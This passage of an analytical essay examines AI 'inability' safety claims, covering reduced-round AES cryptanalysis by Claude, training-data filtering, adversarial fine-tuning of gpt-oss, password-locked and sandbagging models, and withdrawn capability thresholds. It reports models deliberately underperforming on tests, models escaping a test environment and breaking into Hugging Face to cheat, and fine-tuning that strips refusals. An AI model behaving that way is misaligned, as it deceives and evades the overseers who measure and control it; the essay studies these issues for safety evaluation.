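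Claude found a summary of the pattern that stays the same whatever the value of one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte. This works because the table AES uses to substitute one byte for another follows an algebraic formula, which the designers chose partly because it provably helps against differential cryptanalysis. At first, computing the summary took as much work as it saved, but Claude then found faster ways to compute it. The final attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how one counts them, so it is about 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack, which takes 2^99.

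Nobody can run an attack of this size, so Nasr and Carlini checked it with two smaller tests. The attack recovered all eight keys they tried on a miniature version of AES with 24-bit keys. It also recovered 50 out of 50 keys on real seven-round AES, where they used their knowledge of the key to skip the steps that would take too long.

Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best attacks on reduced-round AES in about a week, with no further training after its first runs failed. A tester who had stopped at the model's first answer would have concluded that it could not do this, and could have quoted the model's own explanation, which many experts would have found convincing. The first runs were a weak search because the model was hardly trying, so their failure was little evidence of what it could do.

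The template might not have prevented this mistake, because it depends on what the testers know. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue as long as they know of an approach that will predictably bring large improvements. The researcher at Anthropic knew from experience that models stop too early, so they had a reason to continue. A tester without that experience could have followed the same rule in good faith and stopped. The template also depends on the testers' budget, and few tests of a single ability cost $100,000.

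A developer who had claimed only that "this model cannot break AES in practice" would still have been right after the week's work, with plenty of room for error. *some notes about anthropics new results* calls the attack a modest improvement on the 2013 work, and far from practical. The attacker still has to persuade the owner of the key to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. Because this is the largest requirement, Nasr and Carlini accept that the overall difficulty of their main attack has not fallen. A version that balances the number of messages against time and memory improves on the best earlier figure by 2.7 bits, or a factor of about six.

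People also found the weakness. On 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement, four academic cryptographers submitted their own improvement to the 2013 attack. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also exploit the algebra of the substitution table, and they remark that its usefulness for attacks of this type had "surprisingly remained unexamined". Given the date, they were probably not responding to Claude's result. Specialists had apparently overlooked the idea for 13 years, and when Claude first gave up, it was repeating what most of them would have said.

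### How a model differs from a cipher

Cryptographers ask what any attacker could do to one particular cipher, while a developer making an inability argument asks what one particular model could do to any target. The developer has an advantage because it can copy the model, reset it, retrain it and run it thousands of times on the same problem, whereas a cryptographer cannot measure how good a foreign intelligence agency is at breaking codes.

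But the attacker includes both the model and a user with prompts, tools and other software, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after testing ends. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which substantially improved what existing models could do by having them write out their reasoning step by step before answering. They expect more such advances and think testers will probably not find the best set-up for any given task.

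Evidence that an AI model cannot do something also has less time to build up. AES has stayed the same since 2001, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. When a developer releases a new model, most of the old test results apply to the previous one. They still have some value because a new model usually resembles the last, but the old tests could not measure the ways in which the new model is better. Even a single product may change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that companies often build on models owned by others, who can update them without notice.

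Cryptanalysts can attack the real cipher, and anyone can confirm a key they recover. AI testers often have to use proxy tasks, and may disagree about what a score means. Breaking a well-known cipher makes a cryptanalyst famous, but AI testers may have a reason not to look too hard for a capability. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead developers to choose tasks at which the model does badly. Unlike a cipher, a model may also recognise a test and deliberately do worse than it could.

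We can also learn more from a cipher's structure than from a model's weights. A cipher's designers can explain what each step is for, and cryptanalysts can work out how much harder each extra round makes the attack. A developer can inspect all of a model's weights but usually cannot tell from them why the model failed a task or how close it came to succeeding.

A developer can often limit the damage when an inability claim about an AI model turns out to be false. If someone breaks a cipher, nobody can stop those who stored old encrypted messages from reading them. But if a hosted model turns out to be more capable than its developer thought, the developer can restrict it or switch it off to prevent further harm. This is only possible while the developer controls the weights.

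### The case for inability arguments

Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument that a model will not do something. A developer can make it with existing tests. It also works whatever the model's aims are, provided the tests bring out what the model can do. If the model could not do serious harm either way, the developer does not have to establish whether it is honest or well-meaning. The argument does not depend on safeguards, so it still holds if someone steals the weights.

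An inability argument can also be very strong. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, an early language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is hard to dispute. When a model is that far from dangerous, flaws in individual tests matter little, because all the tests would have to be wrong by a wide margin for the model to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend also testing a model on easier versions of the dangerous task to show how far it is from doing the real one. They call the gap between the hardest version it can do and the real task a "margin of safety". Cryptanalysts do something similar when they attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds.

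The AI Security Institute adds that writing the argument down makes its premises explicit, so people can say which one they doubt. It also expects later safety cases, which rely on safeguards, to still need some inability claims. For example, a developer who relies on a monitoring system has to argue that the model cannot evade it.

The inability argument gets weaker as models improve, as its supporters acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues rate it strong for current systems but say it scales poorly to more capable ones. They reason that a model able to do half of all intellectual work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute says that confidence should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, because small doubts about the tests or the threshold then begin to matter.

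### The case against

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case doubted that its tests could support its conclusion even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model tested. They asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly at DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth it would need to do harm in real use. They reached the same verdict on its situational awareness. The stealth tests were also not fully independent, so several failures may have provided little more evidence than one.

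They also objected more generally that tests of behaviour alone cannot justify a decision on which many lives might depend. They pointed out that regulators in aviation and nuclear power also examine how an organisation designs and checks its products. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about how certifiers approved flight software. The objection would go too far if it meant that failed searches are never good enough, since banks rely on AES largely because searches for weaknesses in it have failed. But those searches have been public and have lasted 25 years, while the tests of Gemini were one company's examination of its own product.

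DeepMind listed several possible flaws in its argument but said the argument would still hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

A test that is good enough for one decision may not be good enough for another. Some of the same reviewers address this in a later study, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Barrett and colleagues imagine a company that wants an AI agent to write the software for robots that work alongside people. They ask decision-makers to list the simplifications in a safety argument and judge whether each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. A proxy task is one such simplification. A capture-the-flag score may be accurate enough for deciding whether to let a research team use a model,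 but not for deciding whether to let the model write code that moves a robot's arm. Barrett and colleagues add that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, which developers do not currently provide.

The reviewers also wanted to know how long DeepMind's argument was meant to hold. According to the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind sets its warning thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below them, the company assumes any model it develops before the next round of tests will also be safe in that respect. That assumption is a forecast of how fast abilities grow. A test of one model cannot support the forecast without earlier models' scores to show the trend, and even a steady trend could break if the next model is trained differently or users find a better way to prompt it.

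## Attempts to give AI inability claims a stronger basis

Most AI inability claims mean only that testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it. Developers and researchers have tried to strengthen these claims by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, searching as hard as a well-funded attacker would, checking how much their searches miss, and allowing a margin for error. A mathematical proof would provide a still stronger basis, if someone could find one that applies.

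### Removing knowledge from the training data

A model that has never read about a subject should be little help with it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. They had another AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In a less strict version, a second model checked the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless.

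O'Brien and colleagues checked what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so a model could beat chance without having the knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they had the model rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

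Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of their choice. Within a few hundred steps, fine-tuning usually undoes the safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. But they did well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

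After filtering, a model can therefore still learn the subject, but restoring the lost knowledge is expensive. The inability claim becomes a claim about cost, which researchers can measure. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs takes about ten hours on a single high-end GPU and costs about $50.

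They also measured the price for models that learn from protein sequences. They trained models without any viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences until the models predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models did. The computing cost about $1 for a model with 150 million weights, $15 for 650 million and $47 to $79 for 3 billion. If the trend continued, fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights would cost somewhat over $100,000. That is a long extrapolation from three small models, but the estimate is well within the $300,000 budget that Blaze and colleagues assumed for a corporate department in 1995.

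O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but expect good training text to be harder to obtain. The documents and test questions they used had cost their original makers more than $200,000, and a real weapons dataset would need rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable for some subjects but weak for viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public. An attacker may not even need viral data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 per cent of its gap to the unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 33 per cent on a separate set of tests.

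More precise filtering of training data weakens the unwanted ability more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases about medicine, which stood in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent reduction was about 30-fold. But an attacker can fine-tune the filtered model instead of repeating the lost training from the beginning. Restoring the medical knowledge this way took only 13 times as many tokens as undoing a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. A factor of 13 adds less than four bits of security. *DETER* (2026) makes recovery harder by combining filtering with training that pushes the model away from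 the subject, though only in models of up to about a billion weights.

Each of these prices is for the cheapest attack tried so far. Maiwald and colleagues think cheaper ones may exist, such as editing the weights directly. As with RSA, the cost claim depends on a no-known-method claim, namely that nobody knows of a cheaper attack. A published price is still better than a report that only says testers found nothing, because other researchers can try to beat it.

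The result with the answer in the prompt looks more damaging. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This holds for their test, because they designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the passage. But a more capable model might explain a difficult paper or combine several, which would help a reader a good deal.

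O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse. Hacking knowledge also seems hard to filter out, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

### Searching as an attacker would

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025, and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The halving had no visible effect, as the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. OpenAI therefore needed other evidence that the weights were safe to publish.

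In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before its release. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero.

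For biology, they then trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and private datasets. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the hardest ones for the final test.

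The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. Extra training barely improved cybersecurity performance. No version matched o3 overall, and every model tested, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

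This study strengthens the no-known-method claim. It let OpenAI say that a skilled team with some of the best training tools in the world had found no way to raise the model to the danger level, rather than only that the released model had failed its tests or refused to take them. The stronger claim rules out many more attackers. But the score is still only the best that one team reached with the methods it tried, so this remains a no-known-method claim.

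Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they left some methods untried: they used simple tools, had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and did not put the filtered biology documents back. They found that the model often failed at hacking for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. They argue that more training on hacking would not fix such general weaknesses. They may be right, but someone else might fix them with better software, and persistent prompting was enough to get Claude past its first refusals on seven-round AES.

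Repeated attempts would also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges at least once if it made 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but much less so for someone trying to enter a live network unnoticed.

Another weakness of the comparison with o3 is that "o3 is below High" is itself an inability claim. OpenAI had already begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may have been close to the danger level. Because a developer can do little about a model once its weights are public, Wallace and colleagues also relied on an argument that does not depend on inability. Other open models were nearly as capable, so publishing one more would add little risk. They did not fine-tune those models, which probably made gpt-oss look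 further ahead of them than it was. They also warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

### Measuring what a search recovers

A failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the search had a higher chance, d, of finding the ability if the model had it. Researchers can estimate d by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether testers recover it.

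In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on the standard explanations never fully recovered the skill, however many the researchers used.

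The quality of the examples also mattered. When a weaker model supplied them, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but often did far worse than it could with the password. Without any examples, the researchers could still use reinforcement learning, but this needs some successes to reward. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never answered correctly.

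*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest, run by researchers at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly, which is still below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

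The testers were much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored the first sandbagging model's full performance. The testers ran out of time before trying this on the second, but it worked there too when the researchers checked afterwards. The second model's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13, so fine-tuning had apparently taught it something new. Honest models sometimes improved by 10 points, which made them look like sandbagging models. This ambiguity matters less for an inability claim than it did in the contest, because a developer needs to know how well a model can do after fine-tuning and does not have to decide whether it was hiding anything.

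Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden abilities without changing the weights. They recorded a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to the value it had during honest answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the difference in scores. The method also worked on models that had been trained by reinforcement learning to fail whenever they seemed to be taking a test. It failed on models with circuit breaking, and recovered only 44 per cent in one of three locked models made by other researchers.

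If the eleven trials were independent and d were below 76 per cent, all eleven would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. With d at 76 per cent, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the ability is there from 50 to about 19 per cent. But the eleven models all hide an ability in the same way, so they count as fewer than eleven independent trials. The failure with circuit breaking shows that d can be close to zero when an ability is hidden in another way. Taylor and colleagues say that their study, with few models and a single team of testers, cannot support any such figure.

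The experiments also give testers help they would lack in practice. Le and colleagues used the password to record the honest behaviour of their locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that a tester who knows the password does not need to search. It instead writes the opening of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability and gives a rough substitute for honest behaviour.

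Getting correct examples is a bigger problem, because somebody has to be able to do a task to demonstrate it. This method is therefore weakest for abilities that exceed those of the testers. Nobody could have shown Claude an example of its attack on seven-round AES, because the attack did not exist yet. Greenblatt and colleagues add that real hidden abilities may be more deeply ingrained than the ones they planted. In small models that learned to hide a skill from the start of their training, recovering the skill took two to four times as many examples.

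So a high d is plausible when testers can demonstrate the task, fine-tune the model on it and score the results. The contest suggests that d is much lower when testers use prompting alone. These experiments show which failed searches deserve some weight, but they do not change what kind of claim an inability claim is.

### Setting the alarm early

A developer can also allow for what its tests miss by acting before a model becomes dangerous. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says several companies use risk tiers such as medium, high and critical, and take precautions well before the risk becomes intolerable.

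The size of the margin depends on how much users might improve the model after the test, and on how fast new models improve before the next precautions are ready. Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. Let D be the dangerous level, g the factor by which better elicitation could raise the result, T the time until the next precautions are in place, and τ the time in which ability doubles. The alarm should then go off at

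D / (g × 2^(T/τ)).

Suppose D is 40 hours and better elicitation could double the result. The developer tests every six months and needs another three months to install safeguards, so T is nine months.

| Ability doubles every | Where to set the alarm | Ability after nine months if the alarm was at 7.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.9 hours | 24 hours |
| 6 months | 7.1 hours | 40 hours |
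| 3 months | 2.5 hours | 113 hours |

A developer who expects ability to double every six months would set the alarm at 7.1 hours. If ability doubles every three months instead, a model just below the alarm could be followed by one at nearly three times the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready. The margin depends on progress being no faster than the developer expects. Google DeepMind made the same assumption when it set its warning thresholds.

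The allowance for elicitation is just as uncertain. Wallace and colleagues tried additional methods on hacking, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, and these added at most four percentage points. But *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. For published weights, g has to cover every improvement users will make for as long as they keep the model. If elicitation doubled a model's ability every two years, an eightfold margin would last six years.

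The formula first needs a number for D, the dangerous level, but companies describe that level in words such as "significant" or "material" help to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this leaves developers to use their own judgement. Without a number for D, the margin below it has no definite size. Tiers can still help, because a company can agree in advance what it will do when a model reaches the lower tier, even if nobody can say how far away the higher one is.

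Sudden progress is harder to allow for. A developer can reduce T by testing whenever it trains a model with substantially more computing power, instead of waiting for a fixed date. The Forum suggests using computing power as a first signal and then comparing the new model with an older one. This approach would detect an unusually large model but not a new technique that makes existing models more capable.

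A margin makes an inability claim more like a claim of computational infeasibility, because people can try to forecast how fast the margin will shrink. Cryptographers can tolerate errors in that forecast because they often start with a margin of 2^40 or more. In the example, the developer's margin is a factor of less than six.

### What a proof could rule out

Some mathematical limits apply to every program, including a trained model. Suppose somebody encrypts a file with a random 256-bit key, and a model can only guess keys and check them. However the model is trained or prompted, even 10^30 guesses would give it only about a 10^-47 chance of finding the key, and Landauer's limit keeps an ordinary computer from counting through all the keys.

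But the limit doesn't rule out stealing the key. The model might find a copy in a computer's memory, exploit a bug in the encryption software, or persuade an employee to hand it over. It might also discover a weakness in the cipher. A developer who claims that the model cannot read the file has to argue that each of these approaches will fail too, and the evidence for that is again that nobody has found a way.

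Theorems about hard problems are similarly narrow. They usually show that no program can solve every case of a problem, or solve it quickly as the cases grow. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever crash. An attacker, though, needs only one flaw in one program, and AI models already find such flaws. The computation a language model can do for each token is also limited, but a model can get round this by writing out more steps or running another program.

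Proofs that a model cannot do a task are more useful when engineers can choose the task. If a laboratory machine accepts an order only with a fresh random code, and nothing the model has seen depends on that code, the model can only guess it. Dangerous knowledge is different, because a model can often infer a missing fact from related ones or look it up. The code is also a safeguard, so it protects people only while its holders keep it secret.

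## How long AI inability claims have lasted

Developers usually publish test results for a new model with a statement of whether it has reached certain levels of dangerous ability. A statement that it has not is a dated inability claim, so it is possible to track how long such claims last. Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped making four of them.

### Four claims that developers withdrew

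Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold of dangerous ability, or if the company cannot show that it is well below one. One threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the existing safeguards, called ASL-2, remained appropriate because the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company had tested six versions of the model and used the highest score. But performance had improved in every area, and Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

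Claude Opus 4 followed three months later. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but it "could not rule out" that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. It also noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches the threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below the threshold, and Anthropic ruled out the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4.

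In April 2025, OpenAI judged its model o3 to be below High, the second-highest level in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice do severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the two performed similarly on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, so better scores do not explain why OpenAI judged o3 to be below High but did not make the same claim for ChatGPT Agent.

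In cybersecurity, the scores did rise. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. On 18 December, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* still placed that model below High but predicted that models would soon cross the threshold. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* announced the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

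A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that its new models could find flaws and build pieces of attacks, but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in its next model, Astra. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

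| Claim about the company's models | Last clean finding | Withdrawal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: well below the weapons threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3 months |
| OpenAI: below High in biology and chemistry | o3, April 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | about 3 months |
| OpenAI: below High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.2-Codex, 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 49 days |
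| OpenAI: below Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | Astra, 7 August 2026 | 29 days |

Astra is the only one of the four models that its developer later found to have the ability. The other three withdrawals were precautions, and those models may have been below the threshold. OpenAI's models went from below High to Critical in cybersecurity in 259 days.

### What the intervals measure

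The intervals are short partly because developers test often. If a company assesses a new model every month, its last clean finding will be about a month old when the claim fails, even if the claim had been true for years. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and for the next 32 months none of its models came close enough to Critical in cybersecurity to worry the company. The 29 days show only how little warning there was after the last clean finding.

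The withdrawals also leave the older findings intact. Nobody has shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do what Anthropic said it could not. The wider claim, that no Anthropic model had the ability, is the one that failed. A customer choosing an old model can still get some use from its test results, but a hospital planning its defences needs the wider claim, because attackers will use the best model they can get.

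OpenAI's record allows a rough estimate of the hazard rate. In April 2025, when the company adopted the second version of its framework, its models were below High in all three areas. The claim about biology and chemistry lasted three months from then, and the one about cybersecurity almost ten. The claim about self-improvement was still standing in July 2026, after nearly fifteen. That makes two failures in about 2.3 years of combined exposure, or

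h ≈ 2/2.3 ≈ 0.9 per year.

If the failure rate were constant, such a claim would have a 58 per cent chance of failing within a year. Two failures are consistent with any rate from 0.1 to 3 per year, but even the lowest is above the 6 per cent a year for ciphers that had survived a first round of review. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI claims, because a cipher counts as broken only when somebody publishes an attack, while OpenAI gave up both claims when it only suspected they had failed.

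### How fast the abilities grew

The AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own. In May 2026 the institute reported that this length had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Task length would grow eightfold in a year if it doubled every four months, and fourfold if it doubled every six. If today's best model can complete tasks a tenth as long as the dangerous ones, a later model would reach the dangerous length in about 13 months at the faster rate or 20 months at the slower one.

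Steady growth of this kind can look like a sudden jump to a tester who uses only hard tasks. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, keeps a private set of easy, medium and hard challenges. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hard ones stayed near zero until the middle of 2025 and reached roughly 60 per cent by late autumn. Success on the easy and medium ones had been climbing steadily for 18 months. The hard tasks alone would have given no warning, because a score of zero does not show how far a model is from succeeding. Part of the jump came from better elicitation, through improved tools around the models, rather than from new abilities in the models themselves.

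Irregular also reported that models in November 2025 still could not carry out a whole intrusion without people, because they lost track of long plans and of what they had learned about a network, and often failed to recover from dead ends. The company was cautious about treating these limits as stable, and events within eight months justified that caution. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw and moved from one system to the next, according to CSIS's account of OpenAI's preliminary report.

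The disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in came 12 days after the GPT-5.6 card, which stated that the new models could not complete an attack on a hardened target. Astra was not involved. Both statements could be true, since Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target under OpenAI's framework. But few people who read the card's claim on 9 July would have expected such a break-in to be possible.

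Progress in codebreaking was similarly quick. In July 2026, after the attack on HAWK, Anthropic wrote that models had gone "in just one year" from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. This is a company's summary of its own field, not a measurement, and it somewhat understates what the earlier models could do, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could already break a few of the weak schemes in CryptanalysisBench. But the later ability is well documented, and a safety argument from the summer of 2025 that relied on models being poor cryptanalysts would have been badly out of date a year later.

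Developers mostly anticipated when their own inability claims would stop being true. Anthropic warned about its next model three months before Opus 4, OpenAI warned about biology a month before ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI's prediction about cybersecurity came true in seven weeks. Experts forecasting further ahead did much worse in a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Despite their knowledge of virology, they expected models to reach a certain level on a virology test years later than testing showed the models had reached it. One question about one test is weak evidence about experts in general, but anyone who had used those forecasts to decide when to prepare safeguards would have started too late.

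### The Gemini case after a year

Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by stealth is the inability claim that outsiders have examined most closely. The outside review appeared in April 2026. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. They also noted that DeepMind had not shown that the model was using its full ability on the tests.

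Each of the six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, which is as long as the longest interval in the table above and three times as long as the shortest. At that pace, a review that began on the day of a clean finding could end after the developer had withdrawn the claim. The reviewers think closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early, on grounds they found at the start, and ask for the missing information.

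In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues tried to apply DeepMind's argument to their imaginary robot company and found that it did not transfer. DeepMind had assumed that its own staff would oversee the model. A customer who buys access to Gemini does not get those staff, so Barrett and colleagues argue that the supposed inability case was really a control case.

Barrett and colleagues kept the inability argument as one branch of a new safety case that relied mainly on controls, such as monitoring the code the model wrote. They listed 18 objections to the whole case, 11 of them about the inability branch. The problem behind several of these was that a few related tests on a bare model could not show what it would do with tools, memory and a reason to hide its abilities. They concluded that there was "a strong case for removing" the branch. They also expect that inability arguments will probably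 stop being viable for the most capable models, and cite the break-in at Hugging Face.

The count of objections exaggerates the difference between the two approaches, because the inability branch had already been through a hostile review, while the controls were new and there was no evidence about them yet for a critic to attack. Removing the branch makes the safety case more coherent, but the controls still have to work. Barrett and colleagues gave up on a decision to deploy and settled for one to invest in developing the controls further.

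### Claims that have held

Some inability claims have survived. In July 2025, OpenAI judged ChatGPT Agent to be below High in AI self-improvement. It judged GPT-5.6 the same way a year later, even though AI had made great progress in programming by then. In July 2026, the company was still treating its models as High in biology and chemistry and had not raised them to Critical.

Biology also shows that a test score can be a poor guide to real harm. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan if they used an AI model as well as the internet. But in a trial in which 153 people did the practical work, models from the middle of 2025 made no significant difference to how many completed the whole sequence of steps. This supports the claim that those models could not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The support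 is limited because a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, and this one did not test the models of 2026.

The most durable inability claims depend on things that no model can supply. An AI model can explain how to enrich uranium, but the user still needs the uranium, the centrifuges and somewhere to put them. Better prompts don't remove this barrier, though they do weaken claims about what a model knows. A claim based on missing materials also applies only to people who lack them. CSIS points out that a government with a civilian nuclear industry already has many of these materials and may instead lack the expertise that a model can provide.

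Limits on ability also explain much of outsiders' confidence in today's models. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

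The verdict therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and carries over poorly to better ones. Each increase in ability removes some of the reason for thinking the risk low, so Anthropic would need new evidence about its models' aims or its safeguards just to keep the same rating. If safeguards had been the main reason for the verdict, at least part of the assurance would still apply to a more capable model behind the same safeguards. Anthropic has begun to collect new evidence. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to stop relying solely on capability assessments and to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. The first report covered Claude Opus 4.6.

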